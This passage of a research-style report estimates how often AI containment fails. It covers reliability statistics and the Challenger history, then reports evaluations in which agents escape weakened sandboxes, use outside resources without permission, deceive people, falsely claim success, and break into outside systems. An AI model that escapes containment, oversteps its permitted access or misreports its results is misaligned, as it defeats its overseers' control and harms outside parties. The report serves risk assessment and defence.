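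Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also showed how testing can miss the problem. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the combined system fails about 1,000 times as often as calculated, but a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure.

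A developer makes the same assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of a sandbox and a monitor. If one agent in 1,000 gets out and the monitor misses one escape in 1,000, the chance of an unnoticed escape seems to be one in a million. But if the agents skilled enough to get out can also avoid the monitor, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. To estimate this chance, the developer has to test the monitor on agents that have escaped.

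### How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced these limits for decades. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a flight system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement averages about one failure every 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000, and one failure would still be too few for a precise estimate.

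Society may reasonably want failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate in advance. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear reduces risk more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which engineers estimated the average time to the next failure as testing went on. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimate at that point, and after 130 it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them removes less of the risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Similarly, a developer that closes every gap its agents have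 found may have removed the common ones but learned little about the rest.

Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns a system that has run for a period *t*<sub>0</sub> without a failure. Under a flat prior, its chance of surviving a further period *t* is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is ½. A system that has worked for a year has an even chance of surviving another year, and a 91% chance of surviving the next five weeks or so. The Jeffreys prior is more favourable, with a 71% chance of surviving an equal period. Under either prior, a short clean record cannot support a claim about a much longer future. A system would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion under the flat prior.

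An informed prior does little to remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would need to believe beforehand to expect, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the person must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the conclusion came almost entirely from the prior belief.

The formula is less reassuring for a growing business. If a developer's number of agent runs doubles every year, next year's runs will roughly equal all previous runs combined. If there have been no failures so far, the chance of at least one next year is about 50% under the flat prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior. This chance stays about the same each year that passes without a failure, because the number of runs grows as fast as the upper bound on the failure rate per run falls.

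AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many agents at once. A claim that a sandbox fails in fewer than one run in a million requires three million independent clean runs, which a large developer might complete in months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. They warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and recognises a failure when one occurs. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment cannot register an escape, more runs on the same equipment will not reduce that doubt. They also argue that the lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They therefore reject a common reading of their earlier work, that no software can be shown to fail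 less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

#### Road testing

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, made a similar argument about self-driving cars. They put the 2013 rates on American roads at 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers in that respect. The same test for deaths would take 275 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, could cover the first distance in about two months and the second in twelve and a half years.

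Demonstrating an improvement takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, during which roughly 43 people would be expected to die. Likewise, in containment, frequent, mild failures can be measured quickly, but the rare, serious ones that people most want to prevent may not occur often enough for anyone to estimate their rate from experience.

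These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, although developers update their software constantly. Strigini conceded in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that this assumption is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a safety claim would need more evidence than anyone has, even when every past mile counts in full, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

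### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since the prior matters so much, a forecaster should be able to defend it, but few people can defend a complete distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) criticise the habit of choosing a prior for its mathematical convenience. This does little harm when there are many failures, but with few or none, the shape of the prior can determine the estimated rate.

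Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers developed for critical software such as nuclear protection systems, requires only a partial belief. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to self-driving cars. With a record free of failures, it works as follows:

1. The assessor states a belief that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most *ε*". The confidence, here 90%, is called *θ*.
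2. The assessor chooses a claim to test, namely that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is higher than *ε*.
3. Infinitely many priors agree with the stated belief. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.
4. This worst prior allows only two failure rates. It puts a probability of *θ* on exactly *ε*, the highest rate that fits the stated belief. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as a false claim allows.
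5. Bayes' theorem then gives the minimum confidence in the claim after *n* clean miles or runs:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

In the car example, *ε* is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and *p* is the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the stricter target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

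The method also applies to the 15 developer-years without a known theft. Suppose an assessor has reviewed the developers' security and is 80% confident that the rate is at most one theft in 100 developer-years.

| Claim about the rate of theft | Minimum confidence after 15 clean developer-years |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10 developer-years | 94% |
| At most 1 in 20 | 88% |
| At most 1 in 50 | 82% |
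| At most 1 in 100 | 80% |
| At most 1 in 200 | 0% |

The clean record adds useful confidence in the modest claims but almost none in the ambitious ones. The last row is zero because the assessor's belief allows the rate to be exactly one in 100, and no amount of clean exposure would change that. To support a stricter claim, the assessor would need evidence for a stricter belief.

A forecaster can use the same approach to find the highest chance of a theft next year that is consistent with the prior belief and the record. With 80% prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 100, the chance is at most about 7%. The worst prior puts the other 20% on a rate of about seven thefts per 100 developer-years. A much higher rate would probably have caused a theft already, so the clean record makes it much less likely, and a much lower rate would add little to next year's risk. The maximum rises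 to about 12% with 50% prior confidence and about 23% with 20%. Without any prior belief there is no useful maximum, because the worst prior could put all its probability on an extremely high rate.

An obvious objection is that these priors are too pessimistic, since nobody thinks the failure rate must be one of two values chosen to make the evidence look as weak as possible. They can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. If 43 people die during road testing, the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, while the flat and Jeffreys priors require about 6.4 billion.

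Zhao and colleagues reply that the convenient priors give smaller numbers partly because they add optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified. An assessor with good reasons for a less pessimistic view can add it as a condition that the worst prior must also satisfy. The method is not always stricter than the alternatives, as the example of 69 million miles shows.

This reply is convincing for deciding whether to accept a safety claim, since wrongly trusting a dangerous system is usually worse than testing a safe one for longer. It is less convincing for a forecaster who wants accuracy, because always choosing the worst case overstates the risk on average if the stated beliefs are sound. The method is also conservative about everything except those beliefs. An assessor who claims 80% confidence when the evidence supports only 50% will report a maximum risk of 7% instead of 12%, and the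 calculation will not reveal the mistake.

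## Whether the past rate still applies

A bound calculated from past runs holds for future runs only if they resemble the past ones. This applies to every method, including the conservative one. Future runs may differ because agents become more capable, more valuable weights attract stronger attackers, developers start many more runs, or defences change. Better defences reduce failures, and the other changes tend to increase them, so a forecaster has to judge which effect is larger.

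### The arithmetic of a rising rate

If a failure rate doubles every *d* months, the next 12 months bring

*d* × (2<sup>12/*d*</sup> − 1) / (12 × ln 2)

times as many failures as they would if the rate stayed at today's level. With a doubling every four months, the rate reaches eight times today's level by the end of the year and averages about 3.4 times today's level over the year. A forecaster who expects five failures at a constant rate should then expect about 17.

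That factor applies to today's rate, which forecasters rarely know. They usually have last year's average. If the rate was already doubling every four months, that average is about 42% of today's rate, and next year would have eight times as many failures as last year.

A rising rate also makes a past record without failures less informative, because much of it dates from when failures were less likely. Suppose the 15 developer-years without a known theft come from five developers over three years. If the theft rate doubled every four months throughout that period, the record is only as informative as 2.4 developer-years at today's rate. The table shows the chance of at least one theft next year under each trend, assuming the trend held for the past three years and continues.

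| Trend in the theft rate | Expected thefts next year, compared with today's rate | Chance, Jeffreys prior | Chance, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 0.7 times | 3% | 7% |
| Constant | 1 | 13% | 25% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 1.4 times | 32% | 53% |
| Doubles every 8 months | 1.8 times | 41% | 66% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 3.4 times | 65% | 88% |

The trend in the theft rate affects the answer more than the choice of prior does, and a record with no thefts is not enough to estimate that trend. The last row assumes that thefts become more frequent as fast as AI models improve at hacking. Nobody has shown that they do, so the row is not a forecast.

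### How fast agents are improving at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts this at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4 to 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

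These estimates are uncertain, although the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can barely measure those models' abilities. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do. However, the tests do not show how the models would perform against real systems with active defences.

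The failure rate need not double when the length of tasks agents can manage doubles. Suppose the easiest flaw in a sandbox would take an expert 32 hours to exploit, and today's agents can usually manage tasks that take an expert one hour. After five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace, agents can usually exploit that flaw too. The sandbox might rarely fail in the first year and then start to fail often, with its failure rate rising much faster than the agents' abilities. If a sandbox had no flaw within the agents' reach, its failure rate would hardly change.

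Open paths depend less on an agent's skill than on how often people make mistakes when setting up a sandbox, so the capability trend is a poor guide to how common open paths are. For sandbox escapes, a reasonable high scenario is that the rate doubles every four months, which can be compared with a scenario where the rate stays constant.

Even if a developer keeps separate records for each named model, a past failure rate may not apply to a newer version of that model. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

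### More valuable weights and many more runs

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several reasons. Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling access and monitoring activity. The company also had to consider that its models might hack their way out, or that someone might use AI models to attack it from outside.

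The oldest developer-years in the theft record deserve less weight than recent ones. In 2020, few attackers had a strong reason to steal GPT-3, and they had no capable AI agents to help them. The absence of a theft that year is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer could resist a government that wants a model like Mythos.

More runs produce more failures even if the failure rate per run is constant, and they multiply the effect of a rising rate. If the number of runs doubles every year and the failure rate per run doubles every four months, the number of failures doubles every three months. The next 12 months would then have about 5.4 times as many failures as they would at today's pace, and 16 times as many as the previous 12.

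Growth can raise the failure rate per run if checks do not keep up. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. Most of these problems were probably not sandbox gaps. But agents that cannot complete a task honestly often look for another way, as they did in OpenAI's July incident, and sometimes that involves leaving the sandbox.

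### Reasons to expect a falling rate

Developers usually strengthen their defences after a failure, so the past failure rate may overstate the future one. Anthropic acknowledged that before its July disclosures it had relied largely on one layer of protection in its hacking tests, the configuration of the environment. It has since added monitors that block escape attempts and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It has also asked outside testers to verify every environment before use and to have the model try to break out under close supervision.

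Its earlier effort, begun in April, addressed theft more directly. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A forecaster who ignored these substantial changes would probably overestimate the risk from a given attacker.

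There is still little evidence that they worked. When Anthropic searched recent internal tests, it found no agent that had broken through a sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The April effort had also overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones, where the company's known incidents took place. Hardening lowers the rate only for the routes it covers, and at OpenAI, agents found a new flaw in a package server after the company had fixed the known ones.

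The Space Shuttle's engines provide a longer record of repairs. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman counted about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the chance of three or fewer in the second half would have been only about 1%, so the repairs had very likely helped. Feynman still expected at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one per 500 engine flights, and noted that some fixes might not have addressed the true cause.

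Statisticians can estimate such a decline if there are enough failures. Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models, formulas in which the failure rate changes as engineers repair a system, to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's self-driving cars. They compared each model's past forecasts with what happened and corrected for its errors, rather than relying on any one model. Developers could do the same with blocked escape attempts, which are probably common enough to show a trend.

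But such a trend may not show whether containment is improving. Zhao and colleagues warn that fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean a safer car, because drivers who trust the car more may intervene less often when they should. Fewer blocked escapes could likewise mean that agents try less often or that the monitor misses more attempts.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, every new AI model would start without a record. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider the rule too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant, but someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

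Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked this out for an old system and a replacement that engineers believe to be no worse. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails in at most one use in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one fails no more often than the old one. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 89%. In the remaining 11% of cases, the new system could in principle fail every time, so its expected failure rate before any testing could be as high as

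0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

In general, the worst-case probability that the new system fails is 1 − (*c* − *α*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the bound on the old system's failure rate, *α* is the doubt about that bound, and *c* is the confidence that the new system is no worse. If *c* is no larger than *α*, the worst case is certain failure, so the old record sets no limit on the new system's failure rate.

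The result improves quickly as the new system is tested. The table compares the worst case with Laplace's rule of succession, which here does not use the old record.

| Clean runs of the new system | Worst case using the old record | Rule of succession without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The old record helps most at the start, when there is little other evidence. After that, the worst case cannot fall below the old system's bound of one in 1,000 (0.1%) unless the assessor can justify a stronger belief. For example, if the assessor justifiably believes there is a 50% chance that the old system never fails, the worst case falls to about 0.004% after 10,000 clean runs.

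A forecaster might instead use the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 clean runs is 2.6 failures per 100,000 uses, while this prior gives about 0.9. Clean runs quickly make high failure rates implausible, but if the old system had such a rate, the new one could have improved just enough to pass the tests while still failing fairly often. Using the old distribution gives too little weight to that possibility. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend worst-case methods of this kind to the chance that software will keep running without failure.

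#### A new agent in an old sandbox

When a developer puts a new model in an existing sandbox, the sandbox stays the same but the demands on it change. Littlewood and colleagues expect their mathematics to also apply to an unchanged system in a new environment, provided there is reason to believe the new environment is no more stressful. As a warning, they cite the Ariane 4 navigation unit that engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing the new rocket would be no more stressful for it. The first Ariane 5 flight failed in 1996.

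A more capable agent puts more stress on a sandbox. To apply the old record to a new model with 90% confidence, the developer would need evidence that the model is no better at breaking barriers, is no more inclined to try, and has similar tasks and permissions. Given the trend in capabilities, a frontier model is unlikely to be no better at breaking barriers than its predecessors.

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that can support a claim that a new system is no worse than the old one, some better suited to sandboxes than others. Using better development methods is weak evidence, because good methods sometimes produce a bad system. Fixing known faults is more specific, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Adding an independent monitor is stronger still. If the monitor can only stop runs, every run that gets past the new system would also have got past the old one,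 unless the monitor introduces a vulnerability.

Stress testing can also justify applying a past failure rate to new conditions, but only if the new conditions are easier. Suppose agents escape in one of every 1,000 hacking tests and one of every million office tasks. A workload that is half hacking tests then has about 50 failures per 100,000 runs, and one with 5% hacking tests has about 5. The rate from the first workload is a safe upper estimate for the second, but using the second to estimate the first would understate the risk about tenfold. Similarly, a developer could use the record of its strongest model, run without safeguards, to support claims about a weaker model with safeguards.

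### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Those flights give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1 in 26, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 50. Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean an average of one loss in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

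Twenty-four safe flights were too few to settle the disagreement. The chance of that record was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', so it favoured the managers by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. The history of solid-fuel rockets, the kind used as the shuttle's boosters, supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them was about twice the rate for a single rocket.

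NASA replied that these rockets had carried no crew and that crewed flight was necessarily more reliable. This argument for a different reference class might have justified a somewhat lower rate, but it could not justify one a thousand times lower than the engineers' estimate.

#### How near misses came to look normal

The flights had also provided warnings. Hot gas had repeatedly leaked past or eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, which were not designed to allow either. After one flight, the erosion was a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be.

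In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People at NASA and its contractor saw unexpected damage, analysed it, and accepted it as a tolerable risk. When the next flight returned safely, they used that level of damage as the starting point for the next decision. In her account, they mostly followed their organisations' rules, which made the drift hard for them to see.

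The definition of a failure can also change. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in shuttle engines, NASA counted only a complete fracture as a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had failed by that definition. An AI developer could likewise keep its failure count low by classifying an incident as a configuration problem if an agent reaches the internet but harms nobody. Anyone who compares failure counts over several years needs to check that the definition stayed the same.

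Near misses are useful evidence if people count them. Suppose agents break through a developer's outer barrier in 20 of 100,000 runs and an inner barrier stops all 20. For fewer than one run in a million to end in an escape, the inner barrier must stop more than 199 of every 200 agents that reach it. Twenty successes are too few to show this, because they are compatible with an inner barrier that fails up to 14% of the time. OpenAI had warnings of this kind in May and June 2026, when agents got through its package server. Other agents later used the same route to attack Hugging Face.

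### The anthropic shadow

Some failures might be missing from the record because nobody would be left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can destroy all observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. No observer's past can include an eruption that killed everyone, however common such eruptions are. They conclude that if an event would certainly cause extinction, historical estimates of its frequency deserve no confidence at all.

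Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake because survival is itself evidence. Suppose the chance of a fatal eruption in each generation is either 10% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving 50 generations is about 0.5% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. People whose species has lasted that long should therefore favour the lower rate by about 185 to 1, even though they could not have observed anything else.

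Eruptions that are only sometimes fatal need a further step. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each generation and *q* the chance that life survives one. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* generations without extinction is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Everything before *q*<sup>*k*</sup> is the usual formula for *k* heads in *n* coin flips. Since *q*<sup>*k*</sup> is the same for every value of *p*, it does not affect the comparison between eruption rates, and the survivors can estimate *p* from the observed frequency as they would for a coin. Thomas explains the apparent paradox as two effects that cancel out. Among worlds that survive, the true rate tends to be higher than the observed one, because worlds with many eruptions are more likely to die out. But survival also makes a low rate more probable.

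The opposing intuition comes from cases such as a study of people aged 100, which finds that their diet never gave any of them a fatal heart attack. Their survival is little evidence that the diet is safe, because the researcher would have studied only survivors even if it were harmful. If the researcher had chosen them at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas argues that the first case is a misleading comparison because nobody selected humanity for having survived.

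The reply depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. But two widely discussed rules, one of which gives extra weight to worlds with more observers, agree in simple cases where all surviving worlds have the same population. The critics therefore have the stronger position on estimating rates.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes no difference for most containment failures, because people are still there to investigate and count them after a theft of weights or a break-in at another company. The shadow could matter only for a failure that killed everyone. If Thomas is right, the absence of even that kind of failure is ordinary evidence that such failures are rare, though it is weak evidence because capable agents have existed for only a few years.

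Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. If a developer went out of business after losing its weights, a forecaster who studied only today's developers would miss the theft. The forecaster can avoid this by counting every company that has ever held frontier weights, including those that have closed.

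## What deliberate tests of containment show

Evaluators can test how a new model behaves in a faulty sandbox by building one with a deliberate weakness and putting the model inside. Because the weakness is always present, the results are conditional probabilities. They estimate how likely a model is to get through a weakness if it tries, or how likely it is to try without being told to. The chance of a failure in ordinary use also depends on how often sandboxes have such weaknesses, which these tests do not measure.

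### Escaping on request: SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, a test set built by Marchand and colleagues, has 18 scenarios in which a model can run commands inside a container, a type of sandbox that shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine. The researchers gave every container a known weakness. The weakness is in the software that coordinates groups of containers in four scenarios, in the software that runs a single container or its settings in eight, and in the kernel in six. The researchers told the model to get out, but not which weakness to use. They ran each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a model that escaped only reached another closed environment.

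Requiring the model to retrieve a file from the host kept false claims of success out of the results. DeepSeek-R1, for example, claimed success in 87% of its failed runs.

A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to solve it, and two others checked the ratings. The large models did well at levels 1 and 2, where the scenarios resemble common configuration mistakes and should take a professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, with a 95% interval of 26% to 56%. No model succeeded at levels 4 and 5. The table gives success rates across all levels.

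| Model | Runs in which it got out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Each model had only five attempts at each scenario. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success chance of up to 45% per attempt, so they are weak evidence that the model can't solve that scenario.

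GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Reluctance is another possible explanation. Wording typical of a refusal appeared in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, and it gave up early in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 always kept trying until its budget ran out. If reluctance lowered GPT-5.2's score, the 27% figure understates what it could do under instructions it was less likely to refuse.

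#### Two months later

Within two months of publishing these results, the researchers tested several newer models. Claude Mythos Preview got out at least once in all 18 scenarios. This 100% counts scenarios with at least one escape, so it isn't comparable with the 49% for Opus 4.5 (56% in the updated part of the paper). A model with a 50% chance of escaping on each attempt would get out at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

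Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs. If it had the usual 90 runs, it succeeded in about 84% of them, far above Opus 4.5's rate. Some of that gain may come from the newer models' much larger token budget. In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the model tried to break it. Counting these runs as failures is reasonable because a crash in real use would probably alert someone, but they do not show that the model lacked the skill to get out.

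#### Known weaknesses only

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that all the successful escapes in the original results relied on known misconfigurations or published flaws. The researchers used a fixed set of weaknesses so that they could compare models fairly. The scores therefore do not measure a model's chance of finding a new flaw, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

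Finding a weakness and exploiting it can be separate difficulties. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, its success on hard scenarios roughly doubled. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.

While the test was being developed, models also found four escape routes that nobody had intended, which the researchers closed before the final runs. The researchers specialize in sandbox security, yet they had accidentally left these gaps in a set of only 18 scenarios. The environments were unfinished, so this does not give a rate for finished ones, but it suggests that accidental gaps are not especially rare.

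The results apply to ordinary containers, and the test excluded attacks on the virtual machine itself. Large cloud providers typically use stronger isolation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum for a strong barrier, with a container inside it as an additional layer.

### Leaving without being told to: Siren

A model that can leave a sandbox may still stay inside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure whether models leave when they can. In the test, Claude models worked on routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help with the task.

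Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easy-to-find misconfiguration or flaw, so that the results would depend more on a model's willingness to escape than on its skill. Some tasks were impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Messages urged the model to search everywhere or stressed urgency, but none gave it permission to leave. The researchers ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

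According to Infobae, Siren records whether a model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found there, and whether no reasonable reading of the task allowed that use. In this report, "misuse" means the last of these.

| Models | Looked or tried to reach outside | Misuse | The same, outside reach, after researchers stated the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | About 2% or less |
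| Claude Mythos 5.1 | — | 12.7% | — |
| Claude Mythos 5 | — | 25.8% | Nearly 25% |

A dash means that none of the accounts cited here gives the figure.

Some press reports confused these outcomes. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, presents the misuse rates as the share of cases in which models tried to leave. Recent models looked or tried to reach outside at least 13 times as often as those rates suggest. The rate of containment failure lies between the two columns, because the misuse rates leave out agents that breached containment by reading a forbidden file but never used its contents, while the 21–32% includes attempts that failed.

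The results are less precise than the number of scenarios suggests, because the 1,700 scenarios came from only 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. A model that spots the weakness in one scenario may well spot it in others from the same sandbox. If outcomes within a sandbox had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 230.

#### The effect of stated rules

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions. The rules included a ban on reading the host's files outside the workspace and an instruction to stop and report if the model needed access it did not have. According to Clubic, models then went outside 68% to 96% less often. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the rate for recent models fell to about 2% or less.

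With written rules, Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of cases. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, it must have done so in roughly three quarters of cases without them. The rules therefore helped even the least cautious model, but left it about as likely to go outside as a recent model with no rules.

Anthropic saw a similar effect when it replayed part of the real incident involving Opus 4.7. In the original setting, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The instructions in the original exercises did not say which systems were off limits, so the failure rate in those exercises may overstate the risk in runs with clear rules.

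The researchers tested two other protections. A tool for reporting weaknesses reduced outside access by 7 to 33 percentage points. A filter that checks commands before they run blocked the first command towards the bait in 96% to 100% of the misuse episodes, according to Clubic, but the researchers had tuned it on those same episodes. It also did not check every tool an agent can use. With the rules, reporting tool and filter together, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. For two models, the completion rate on tasks that they could have done without leaving also fell by about nine percentage points.

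If a model went through all 1,700 scenarios without misuse, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its misuse rate at about 0.2%. That bound is too low for a new kind of scenario because the filter was tuned and sandboxes were repeated.

### Replaying Anthropic's failed exercise

After finding that Claude had attacked real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic built simulations of the situation. The model had to retrieve hidden information, but could do so only by going outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor ran the simulation and played the people and systems the model encountered. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

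It also tested models on ordinary programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. The table shows both results.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
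| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in roughly 80% of 150 runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That gap is much too large to be sampling error. The absolute rates are less reliable. Anthropic believes they are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour.

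The rates for Mythos 5.1 depended strongly on the situation. It never tried to leave the sandbox in the ordinary tasks, misused what it found in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, and caused severe harm in 33% of the simulated hacking exercises. Someone who had seen only one of these results could have judged the model safe or alarming, depending on which one. A forecaster should use the test that most resembles the planned use, or report the whole range if no test is close.

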